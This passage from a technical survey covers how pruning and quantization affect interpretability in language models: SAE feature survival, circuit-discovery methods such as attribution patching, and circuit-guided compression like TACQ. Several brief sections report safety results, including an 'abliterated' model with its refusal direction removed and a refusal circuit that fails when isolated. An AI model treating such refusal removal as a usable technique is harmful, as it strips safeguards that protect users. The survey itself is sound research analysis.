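Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether the original model's SAE features can still control specific concepts after pruning. They used two scores, each based on switching off the ten features most closely tied to a concept.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned a false shortcut. Suppose its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it partly judges profession by gender. On balanced data, it is right 60% of the time, while a classifier trained without the shortcut is right 90% of the time. If switching off ten gender features raises the first classifier's accuracy to 75%, this closes half the gap, and the score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

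*Targeted probe perturbation* measures how selective the features are. Suppose switching off the features for book reviews lowers accuracy at recognising book reviews by 30 points, electronics reviews by 5 and household reviews by 1. The score is 30 minus the average of 5 and 1, which is 27 points, or 0.27.

The table gives averages for layers 9 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B with 50% of its weights removed. The prediction score is 1 if inserting the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros.

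| Build | Prediction score | Variance explained | Correlation removal | Probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.989 | 87.6% | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 77.8% | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 85.1% | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 82.8% | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning cut the intervention scores by 57% and 79%, but the prediction score stayed high. The prediction score compares a reconstruction with replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. Even so, the shortfall from a perfect prediction score tripled, from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

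Gupte and colleagues report that magnitude pruning lowered correlation removal by at most 60% and probe perturbation by at most 80%, but these figures are close to the averages for the middle layers. Correlation removal fell by 72% at layer 11, and probe perturbation fell by 95% at layer 22. Wanda did much better, but still lowered the two measures by an average of 21% and 28% in the middle layers. At layer 12, the layer in the 2025 table, Wanda lowered correlation removal by 25%, while the variance explained fell only from 87.5% to 85.2%. The earlier study's comparison could not have detected this loss in correlation removal.

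The intervention scores are also noisy. The probe perturbation score was only 0.042 before pruning, so a 28% loss is about one percentage point. At layers 22 and 23, the magnitude-pruned model scored higher on correlation removal than the original, which is unlikely to be a real improvement.

A third test measured *absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because another feature already represents that word. Averaged over all layers, absorption fell only slightly, from 0.084 in the original model to 0.080 after magnitude pruning. The loss of control over concepts therefore can't simply come from more absorption.

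The effects were smaller in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where Wanda lowered the correlation removal score by 10%, though it lowered the probe perturbation score by 32%. In Mistral-7B, neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning lowered the correlation removal score, but SAEs were available for only three layers.

### A bound on the reconstruction error

Gupte and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the reconstruction can get. Let f(x) be the SAE's reconstruction of x, and let pruning shift the activation by δ, from x to x′. The reconstruction error can grow because the activation has moved and because the reconstruction has moved. If the reconstruction never moves more than L times as far as the activation, then

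‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

With an original error of 1, a shift of 0.5 and L = 2, the new error is at most 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. For one weight matrix, the average squared shift is

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x_in‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where ΔW is the change in the weights, x_in is the matrix's input and Σ is the average of x_in x_inᵀ. This is the layer error that GPTQ and SparseGPT minimise, averaged over tokens. Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, and magnitude pruning ignores Σ.

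In the earlier two-weight example for Wanda, magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which adds 4 to the total squared error. Removing the larger weight would add only 0.25.

The measured values of ε² support part of this account. Magnitude pruning had values about twice as large as the other two methods and did the most damage. But Wanda did better than SparseGPT on most of the SAE measures, even though SparseGPT had the lowest values. The middle layers had the lowest values of any layers but the largest average damage. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors carried forward from earlier layers, so they tried pruning early layers less.

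The bound also covers only reconstruction, not the interventions that degraded most. It requires the reconstruction to change smoothly, but the Gemma-2-2B SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. A tiny shift across the threshold can abruptly switch a feature on or off, so no value of L meets this requirement for these SAEs.

### Which features survive rounding

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether individual features survive quantization. Duan ran the original model and each quantized version on the same text, applied the original's SAE to both, and calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two models. A feature *survives* if this correlation is above 0.9. Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B.

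| Bits | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71% | 27.7% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46% |

At 6 bits, Gemma lost almost half its features by this definition while perplexity rose by only 4%. When Duan measured perplexity with longer, overlapping passages, it fell by 3.5% instead. A developer relying on perplexity could therefore think that 6-bit rounding had changed nothing important.

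Most of the lost features were partly preserved, and no active Gemma feature had a correlation below 0.5 at 6 bits. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, 80.1% of features survive 6-bit rounding at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 44.4% at 0.95.

The choice of layer affected survival even more. The 62.4% for Pythia comes from layer 4, but 99.95% of the features survived at layer 2 of the same 6-bit model. Survival falls with fewer bits at both layers, so the general pattern supports Duan's view that the findings don't depend on the choice of layer. But the rates differ too much for one of them to describe a whole model.

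Gemma's perplexity figures weaken the main argument. The original model's perplexity was surprisingly high, at 458.5 with short passages and 46.4 with longer ones. Borobia and colleagues also measured a very high value for this model, 410, and suspect that short passages were part of the cause. But the smaller Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of only 17.7 in their tests, so passage length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both studies may have run Gemma 2 incorrectly, in which case the apparent improvements after rounding are weak evidence about a model that is running properly. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step as features were lost.

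The rounding was also cruder than in most released builds. Duan used one scale for each row of a matrix instead of one for each small group of weights, and did not test GPTQ or AWQ. Perplexity allows a rough comparison with released builds. The Q4_K_S build of Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier raised perplexity by 2.9%, close to the 2.3% rise in the 7-bit Pythia, where 86% of features survived. The two models are very different, so this comparison is not a substitute for testing the build itself.

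### The same features fail under pruning

Duan also pruned both models by magnitude, setting 16% to 18% of the weights to zero to bring perplexity close to that of the 6-bit versions. The pruned and rounded models lost largely the same features. The reported overlap implies that pruning removed about 94% of the features lost to rounding in Pythia, and nearly all of them in Gemma, where pruning did more damage.

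Which features survive therefore seems to depend more on the features than on the compression method. A feature's highest activation in the original model was the best single predictor of its survival. After 6-bit rounding, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This fits the earlier example, in which the same shift silenced a weak feature but barely changed a strong one. Before using a particular feature in a build, a researcher could check its peak activation.

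### Different meanings of survival

These studies use the same word for quite different results:

| Study | SAE used on the build | When a feature or SAE counts as intact |
|---|---|---|
| Gupte and colleagues, 2025 | Original's | Scores are close to those of a newly trained SAE |
| Borobia and colleagues, feature matching | Newly trained | A feature in the new SAE has nearly the same direction |
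| Gupte and colleagues, 2026 | Original's | Scores are close to those on the original model |
| Duan | Original's | The feature is active on the same tokens, to nearly the same degree |

To match features, Borobia and colleagues trained one SAE on the original model and another on each pruned model. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% of the weights removed, 67% of Gemma 3 1B's features survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning.

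These percentages are hard to interpret, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on only 1% to 4% of their features. Pruning can't make the match closer than it is for the unpruned model, so the high survival rates probably arise because the SAEs being compared shared a seed. Borobia and colleagues, who used a single seed as the reference, see the large gap between the survival rates and the 1% to 4% match as evidence that they measured real effects of pruning.

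### Rare features

Borobia and colleagues found that rarely active features survived pruning better than frequently active ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The ranking was similar in nearly every condition they tested. They suggest that frequent features depend on widely shared weights, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

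Shared starting values could produce the same pattern. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so a rare feature may stay closer to its starting values in both SAEs. The two copies would then match regardless of how pruning had changed the model.

Duan used one fixed SAE, which rules out this explanation, and still found that frequent features were more likely to fail, though the effect was modest compared with that of peak activation. The two studies only partly cover the same features because Duan left out the rarest ones. They give no reason to think that rare features are especially fragile, but the very large advantage that Borobia and colleagues report for rare features may come from their method.

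They also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model. They switched off one feature at a time from the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average change was almost identical for both groups, 0.695 and 0.696 in the original Gemma 3 1B. They conclude that survival doesn't predict a feature's importance.

Their procedure may not be able to detect a difference. To switch off a feature, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the predictions with those of the unmodified model. The new SAE they trained for this model left 36.7% of the variance unexplained, so reconstruction error probably caused most of the change in predictions. Comparing with predictions made using the full reconstruction would isolate the feature's effect.

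None of these four studies tested structured pruning, which may delete the layer an SAE was trained on. The largest model they tested had 9 billion weights. Retraining after pruning could move the activations further from those the SAE was trained on, or bring them back towards those of the original model if the retraining uses distillation.

### Danger recognition at 16, 8 and 4 bits

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compares builds by fitting a separate *Jacobian lens* to each. The lens estimates which words a model has ready to use later in its reply. For each layer, it averages how a small change in that layer's activation affects the last layer, then uses this average to convert an activation into a ranking of possible tokens.

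They applied the lens at the last token of the prompt. In each layer, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens were on a fixed list of 170 words about risk, illegality and refusal. They tested 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones, most of which were worded to look dangerous. Their recognition score is the probability that a random harmful request has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition.

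The table also shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Recognition, 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
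| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 | 90.4% → 87.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 | 20.4% → 18.8% |

Recognition hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it changed noticeably in only two models, falling in the smallest and rising in the abliterated one, whose refusal direction had been removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues think rounding partly erased that precise edit. The abliterated model still refused none of the harmful requests at 4 bits, so any recovery was slight. The table gives a single estimate of each change, without a margin of error.

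They also conclude that the main weakness of quantized models is a greater willingness to comply, because words suggesting compliance became more common on harmful requests in several 4-bit versions. The models' answers don't support this, since the share of harmful answers didn't rise in any of the six models at 4 bits and fell slightly in the small Qwen model whose recognition had got worse.

The word list also mixes words that signal recognition of danger with words that signal refusal. A model that isn't going to refuse need not have refusal words ready, so the abliterated model may recognise danger better than its score suggests. The researchers fitted a new lens at each precision, so their results show that recognition remains readable with a refitted lens, but not whether a lens fitted to the original model would work on the compressed one.

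### Whether sparse models are easier to understand

Sparsity might also make a model easier to interpret, because there are fewer connections to trace. There were hints of this in Hassibi and Stork's small logic networks in 1993. Two recent studies tested the idea by comparing circuits, the sets of components that produce individual behaviours.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained sparse models instead of pruning finished ones. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

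The researchers looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other component was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another encodes which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

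A second circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether to close one bracket or two. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

These sparse models are not a form of compression, and Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run. They could not keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using small networks to translate between the two sets of activations, but they call these results preliminary.

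Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, asked whether ordinary pruning brings the same benefit. Zhang pruned an image-classifying vision transformer by 70% and 90%, mostly with Wanda, and then retrained it. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the model's decision on whether an image belongs to that class.

The pruned model looked simpler in one respect, because its neurons formed more separate groups with fewer strong connections between them. A score for this separation rose from 0.27 in the original to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits were no smaller, using 15.0% of components in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the Wanda-pruned versions. Circuits for different classes also overlapped at least as much as before. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the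 model.

This result depends on how Zhang compared the circuits. The model rescales its activations at each layer, so disabling most components amplifies the rest, and a few can then produce the effect of many. This could make pruned circuits look smaller than they were, so Zhang limited the amplification and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well. Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy as a control. On most measures of single neurons, SAE features and explanations of individual decisions, retraining alone changed the model at least as much as 70% pruning did. Comparisons of SAE features before and after pruning and retraining would need the same control.

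The circuits did show where pruning had caused damage. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only the removed weights in one class's original circuit. After Wanda pruning, this reversed 93% of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92%. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy, which may help explain the uneven losses that Hooker and colleagues found in pruned image classifiers.

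The two studies differ in more than how they made the model sparse. Gao and colleagues counted connections, removed far more weights and chose very simple tasks, whereas Zhang counted components and studied image recognition. The difference in counting alone can't explain the gap, since the quotation mark circuit has 12 components and a typical class circuit in the original vision transformer has about 11,000. Zhang also cites a 2026 critique in which Jacob Drori warns that circuits found by this kind of search can follow rules that the model doesn't use.

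Zhang's explanation is that a model trained with few connections can organise its computation around them, while pruning only removes weights from a model that learned its computation without that limit. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

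## Using interpretability to decide what to compress, 2025 to 2026

When Zhang restored only the pruned weights in a class's circuit, most of the damage disappeared. This suggests compressing a model by finding the circuit behind a behaviour, keeping it, and pruning or rounding the rest. Some circuits are small enough to make this attractive. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, looked for the smallest circuits that kept at least 80% of performance in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In these models, 10,000 connections are under 1% of the total, and 100,000 are under 7%.

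The results so far are mixed. Scores adapted from circuit research have helped choose a few weights to keep at full precision. In the most direct comparison, however, an ordinary Taylor score did at least as well as these scores at choosing what to remove.

### Attribution patching

To find a circuit, researchers usually compare two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, the *clean* prompt might be "Alice and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a book to", which should continue with "Alice". The *corrupt* prompt has "Alice gave" instead of "Bob gave", so the answer becomes "Bob". The metric is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupt prompt. If the metric drops sharply, the component matters for this task.

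Testing every connection this way takes a separate run for each. *Attribution patching*, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied to connections between components, estimates all the effects at once from the slopes of the metric:

score = (clean activation − corrupt activation) × slope

If an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupt prompt, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. On the small model GPT-2, finding and checking a circuit took 66 seconds with attribution patching and 3,322 seconds with ACDC, a method that tests connections one by one.

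The estimate fails where the metric levels off. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to 2 and stays at 2 above that. Lowering the activation from 3 to 1 lowers the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two values. With points at 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimated drop is 0.8, much closer to the actual drop of 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that this variant gives better circuits. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, report that attribution patching can also drop heads that work together. They use it only to narrow the search before applying a slower, more accurate method.

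Quantization can also speed up circuit search, but simply rounding everything to 8 bits can hide the effects the search measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *PAHQ* that patching one connection often changes the activations by less than the smallest 8-bit step, so the effect rounds to zero. They kept the head under test at 32 bits and the other heads at 8, which cut ACDC's running time on GPT-2 by about 80%. A circuit search run directly on an 8-bit model could therefore miss connections that the model still uses.

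### Two kinds of faithfulness

A circuit is *faithful* if the model still does the task with everything outside the circuit disabled. The usual score is

F = (metric with circuit only − metric on corrupt prompt) / (metric on clean prompt − metric on corrupt prompt)

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. This score depends on how researchers disable the components outside the circuit. To measure *patching faithfulness*, they replace those components' activations with ones from the corrupt prompt, and to measure *ablation faithfulness*, they use zeros or averages instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices, including which tokens to change and whether to disable components or connections.

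The two scores can differ greatly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and uses them to compress or edit models, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit for the task with two names scored 1.00 by patching but 0.24 when they set the other components to zero. They also looked for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using yes-or-no answers to harmful and harmless requests. The circuit they found recovered 85% of the behaviour under patching. With everything else set to zero, however, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests than to refuse them, so a developer who kept only this circuit to preserve refusal could lose it.

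These circuits also contained about 70% of the model's components, and a high patching score is easier to reach with a large circuit. Smaller circuits often score poorly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 59 faithfulness scores for attribution patching circuits limited to 5% of the model. Seventeen were below 0.3 even on the kind of data used to find the circuit, and four were zero or negative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests.

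### Task-Circuit Quantization

In *Task-Circuit Quantization* (TACQ), Xiao and colleagues apply attribution patching to weights instead of activations. The "clean" model is the original and the "corrupt" model is a rounded copy, both reading the same text. The slope of the loss times a weight's rounding error estimates how much rounding that weight will change the loss. TACQ also multiplies by the size of the weight:

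score = |weight| × |slope| × |rounded weight − weight|

The method has four steps:

1. Quantize a trial copy with GPTQ and record each weight's rounding error.
2. Run calibration data through the original and compute the slopes.
3. Average the scores over the calibration examples and select the top 0.35% of weights.
4. Quantize the model again with GPTQ, keeping the selected weights at 16 bits.

Each selected weight takes about 32 bits, because the file must also record its position. A 2-bit build therefore averages 2 + 0.0035 × (32 − 2) = 2.1 bits per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, computing the slopes took 2.8 hours and 93 GB of GPU memory, far more than GPTQ alone needs.

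Suppose the permitted values are −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and there is room to keep one of two weights at 16 bits:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Slope | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rounded value | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rounding error | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Taylor score (value × slope) | 0.116 | 0.080 |
| TACQ score | 0.0023 | 0.0112 |

A Taylor score would select weight A, which would do more damage if deleted. But rounding barely changes A, so TACQ selects B.

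Xiao and colleagues multiply the score by the weight's size because the recorded rounding errors are only estimates. Without this factor, a weight that landed close to a permitted value in the trial copy would score almost zero, however important it was. The multiplication doesn't really solve this, because the product is still almost zero when the error is. The extra factor may help for another reason.

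The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SliM-LLM was the strongest rival method at 2 bits, and Spider is a test of writing database queries.

| Method | Bits per weight | GSM8K | MMLU | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 73.5% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| SliM-LLM | 2.13 | 20.1% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| TACQ | about 2.1 | 36.1% | 49.2% | 21.9% |
| GPTQ | 3.00 | 52.0% | 56.3% | 36.7% |
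| SliM-LLM | 3.13 | 66.2% | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| TACQ | 3.12 | 67.1% | 63.3% | 60.4% |

At about 2 bits, TACQ's lead was large, although the model still lost half its GSM8K accuracy. At 3 bits, the lead on GSM8K was smaller than the variation between runs.

The 2-bit results also depend on calibrating with examples from the same benchmark as the test. When Xiao and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text instead, accuracy on MMLU's humanities questions fell from 48.0% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. SliM-LLM's accuracy fell to 24.0%. For GPTQ at 4 bits, the choice of calibration text changed MMLU accuracy by less than a percentage point. Choosing weights for a particular task therefore seems to matter mainly below 4 bits, the precision most people use.

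Even the better 2-bit models may not be practical. TACQ's 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.5% on MMLU, while its 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9% and takes up about a third of the space.

### What the circuit idea adds to a Taylor score

Xiao and colleagues also repeated the test with simpler scores, leaving the rest of the method unchanged:

| Score used to select weights | MMLU, 2 bits | MMLU, 3 bits |
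|---|---|---|
| Weight | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Slope | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Weight × slope (Taylor score) | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| Slope × rounding error | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| All three (TACQ) | 49.2% | 63.9% |

The Taylor score alone accounts for 13.0 points of TACQ's 14.4-point lead over SliM-LLM at 2 bits. Including the rounding error adds 1.3 points at 2 bits and about 0.6 at 3 bits. Both gains are small, but the 2-bit gain is probably real, since results at 2 bits varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

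The score taken directly from attribution patching, slope times rounding error, does only as well as the Taylor score, which pruning methods had used for years without any reference to circuits. TACQ also doesn't explain what the selected weights do. It calls them a circuit because the task depends on them, but nobody has traced how they work together.

### Pruning by relevance

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, score weights with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. The method starts with a relevance score at the model's output and works backwards. Each neuron's relevance is split among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

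relevance passed to input i = (contribution of i / total contribution) × neuron's relevance

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this through the layers, with special rules for attention, gives a score for every weight. The method averages the scores over sample texts and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero.

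The sample text determines what the pruning does. Pruning with general text aims to make the model smaller while keeping all its abilities, whereas pruning with examples of one task leaves weights that form a circuit for that task. To correct unwanted behaviour, Hatefi and colleagues compared weights' scores on toxic and general text, then removed those that matter mainly for the toxic text. Orgad and colleagues used a similar comparison to remove weights behind harmful answers.

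Hatefi and colleagues report that the method greatly reduces the size of Llama and OPT models with little loss of performance. But the pruning is unstructured, meaning it removes individual weights rather than whole neurons. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) had already used attribution scores to remove whole neurons for one task, without retraining.

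Relevance propagation also resembles older pruning scores. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. The version for language models adds rules, but it is still basically a Taylor score.

### Circuit scores and Taylor scores on the same pruning task

Seth and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They removed 30% of the heads and MLP units from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without retraining it, and varied only the score used to choose what to remove. They tested the pruned models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

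The circuit methods were attribution patching, EAP-IG, EAP-GP, IBCircuit and CD-T. EAP-GP averages gradients along a different path from EAP-IG. IBCircuit trains a mask to hide as much of the model as possible while preserving the task, and CD-T splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts. IBCircuit and CD-T don't need corrupt prompts. The accuracy column is calculated from the share of the original model's accuracy that each build kept.

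| Score | Type | Accuracy kept | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 75.5% | 11 |
| Taylor | Standard | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
| Attribution patching | Circuit | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | – | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
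| Magnitude | Standard | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Standard | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

The Taylor score kept the most accuracy, and the best circuit method came close. Results for the circuit methods ranged from 50.2% to 98.6%.

Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, but the worst builds were right only 38% of the time. Three quite different scores led to almost the same low accuracy, so these builds probably gave the same answer to nearly every question. If so, always giving the other answer would be right 62% of the time, which is 82% of the original's accuracy. Attribution patching kept 86.6% of the original's accuracy, only slightly more.

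The EAP-IG build had the lowest perplexity of any pruned build but only 43% accuracy. It may have kept more general ability than the others while becoming strongly biased toward one answer. The Taylor build had the best accuracy, but its perplexity rose more than eightfold, which might be acceptable to a developer who wanted only answers to such questions but not to one who wanted a general model.

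Seth and colleagues also found that, across ten ways of choosing components, selections with higher patching faithfulness kept less accuracy (correlation −0.78). Part of this correlation comes from magnitude and Wanda, which are not circuit methods. The components these two methods selected had high patching faithfulness, but pruning with them ruined the model. The result therefore shows that high patching faithfulness does not guarantee a good pruned model, but it is much weaker evidence that better circuits are generally worse for guiding pruning.

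The −0.78 correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed. It was the strongest negative correlation in a larger set of tests by Seth and colleagues, which covered two models and two tasks. They report that the correlation changes sign between tasks.

### The same scores when rounding

For quantization, Seth and colleagues rounded weights to 3 bits and activations to 8, using each of nine scores to choose which 5% to leave unrounded. They then averaged each score's results over two models. Patching faithfulness did not predict how much accuracy the quantized models kept (correlation +0.23, p = 0.55), but ablation faithfulness did (+0.73, p = 0.031). The second result is only suggestive, because it rests on nine averages and a simple correction for testing two correlations would raise its p-value to 0.062.

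They propose that setting components to zero resembles rounding error more than swapping in activations from another prompt does. This is plausible. Zeroing resembles pruning even more closely, so if the explanation is right, ablation faithfulness should also predict which components are safe to prune.

They also argue that mistakes in the ranking matter less under quantization, because a wrongly ranked component loses some precision but stays in the model, while pruning removes it. Their results show no clear advantage from using circuits to assign precision. They say only that it did not do significantly worse than treating all components alike.

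### How much to compress each layer

Interpretability could also guide how much to compress each part of a model. Gupte and colleagues found in a 2026 study that pruning damaged SAE features most in the middle layers. They also tried an uneven pruning schedule on Gemma-2-2B. The share of weights removed starts at 20% in the first layer, rises steadily to 60% by the middle of the model, and stays there, for an average of 50%.

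| Method | Perplexity, 50% in every layer | Perplexity, uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 212 | 148 |
| SparseGPT | 141 | 98 |

The damage appeared in the middle layers, but the schedule spares the early ones because Gupte and colleagues think errors in earlier layers carry through to the middle. The lower perplexity is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show whether the schedule preserved the SAE features better.

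It's also unclear whether the SAE measurements were needed, because Ma and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a model's first and last layers tolerate little pruning. Gupte and colleagues did not compare their schedule with OWL, which sets how much of each layer to prune based on the layer's activation outliers, and they describe their result as preliminary.

In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) developed a score for how much rounding changes attention's output. They used it to round only the attention matrices of Mistral-7B to an average of 3 bits, which avoided 77% to 90% of the perplexity increase caused by GPTQ at a uniform 3 bits.

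On the full model, a much simpler rule worked better than the sensitivity score. It gives each type of matrix a fixed number of bits above or below the average, without measuring sensitivity. The k-quant mixtures in llama.cpp also give certain matrices extra bits. At 4.5 bits, perplexity was 6.93 with the rule and 7.16 with the sensitivity score, compared with 6.64 for the original model. All the results come from a single seed, so the small gap between the two methods may not be reliable.

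The same researchers found a reason for the failure in GPT-2's MLP layers. Their score gave both matrices in a layer the same sensitivity, even though one needed more bits than the other. At an average of 3 bits, perplexity was 121 with the score and 54 with uniform rounding. It fell to 46 when they instead allocated bits by measuring how rounding each matrix affected the model's output.

### When an explanation is a good guide

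Attribution patching, Taylor pruning and TACQ all multiply a slope by a change. They differ in which change:

| Purpose | Change considered |
|---|---|
| Finding a circuit | From the clean activation to the corrupt one |
| Pruning | From the current value to zero |
| Quantization | From the current value to the rounded one |

A score is more likely to be useful for compression if it estimates the effect of the change that compression will make. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on both the clean and corrupt prompts, and the slope is 0.4. Attribution patching gives a score of (5 − 5) × 0.4 = 0, because the component doesn't help distinguish the prompts. But setting the activation to zero, as pruning would, has an estimated effect of 5 × 0.4 = 2. The component might help the model recognise that it is reading a question, which both prompts require. An explanation of how the model chooses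 between "Alice" and "Bob" can reasonably omit this component, but a pruned model still needs it.

This mismatch may explain why the Taylor score beat attribution patching on BoolQ. It would also fit IBCircuit's good result, since IBCircuit uses no corrupt prompts. But CD-T doesn't use them either and was among the worst methods, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

Explanations should also be better at identifying what to protect than what to remove. Circuit methods are used to find the most important components, and TACQ needs only the top 0.35% of weights, which should stand out. Removing 30% of a model depends on ranking its least important parts, many of which have scores so close to zero that small estimation errors can easily change their order. Mistakenly protecting an unimportant weight wastes a few bits, but deleting an important one can ruin the model.

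A program that relies on such scores may also prune both a component and its backup, because, as the 2019 work on attention heads suggested, a component may be redundant only while others can replace it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* points out that a faithful circuit may be incomplete, reproducing the behaviour while leaving out other components that contribute to it.

The examples used to find a circuit limit what compression guided by that circuit can protect, just as calibration text does. This limit matters more for a general assistant than for a model with one narrow task.

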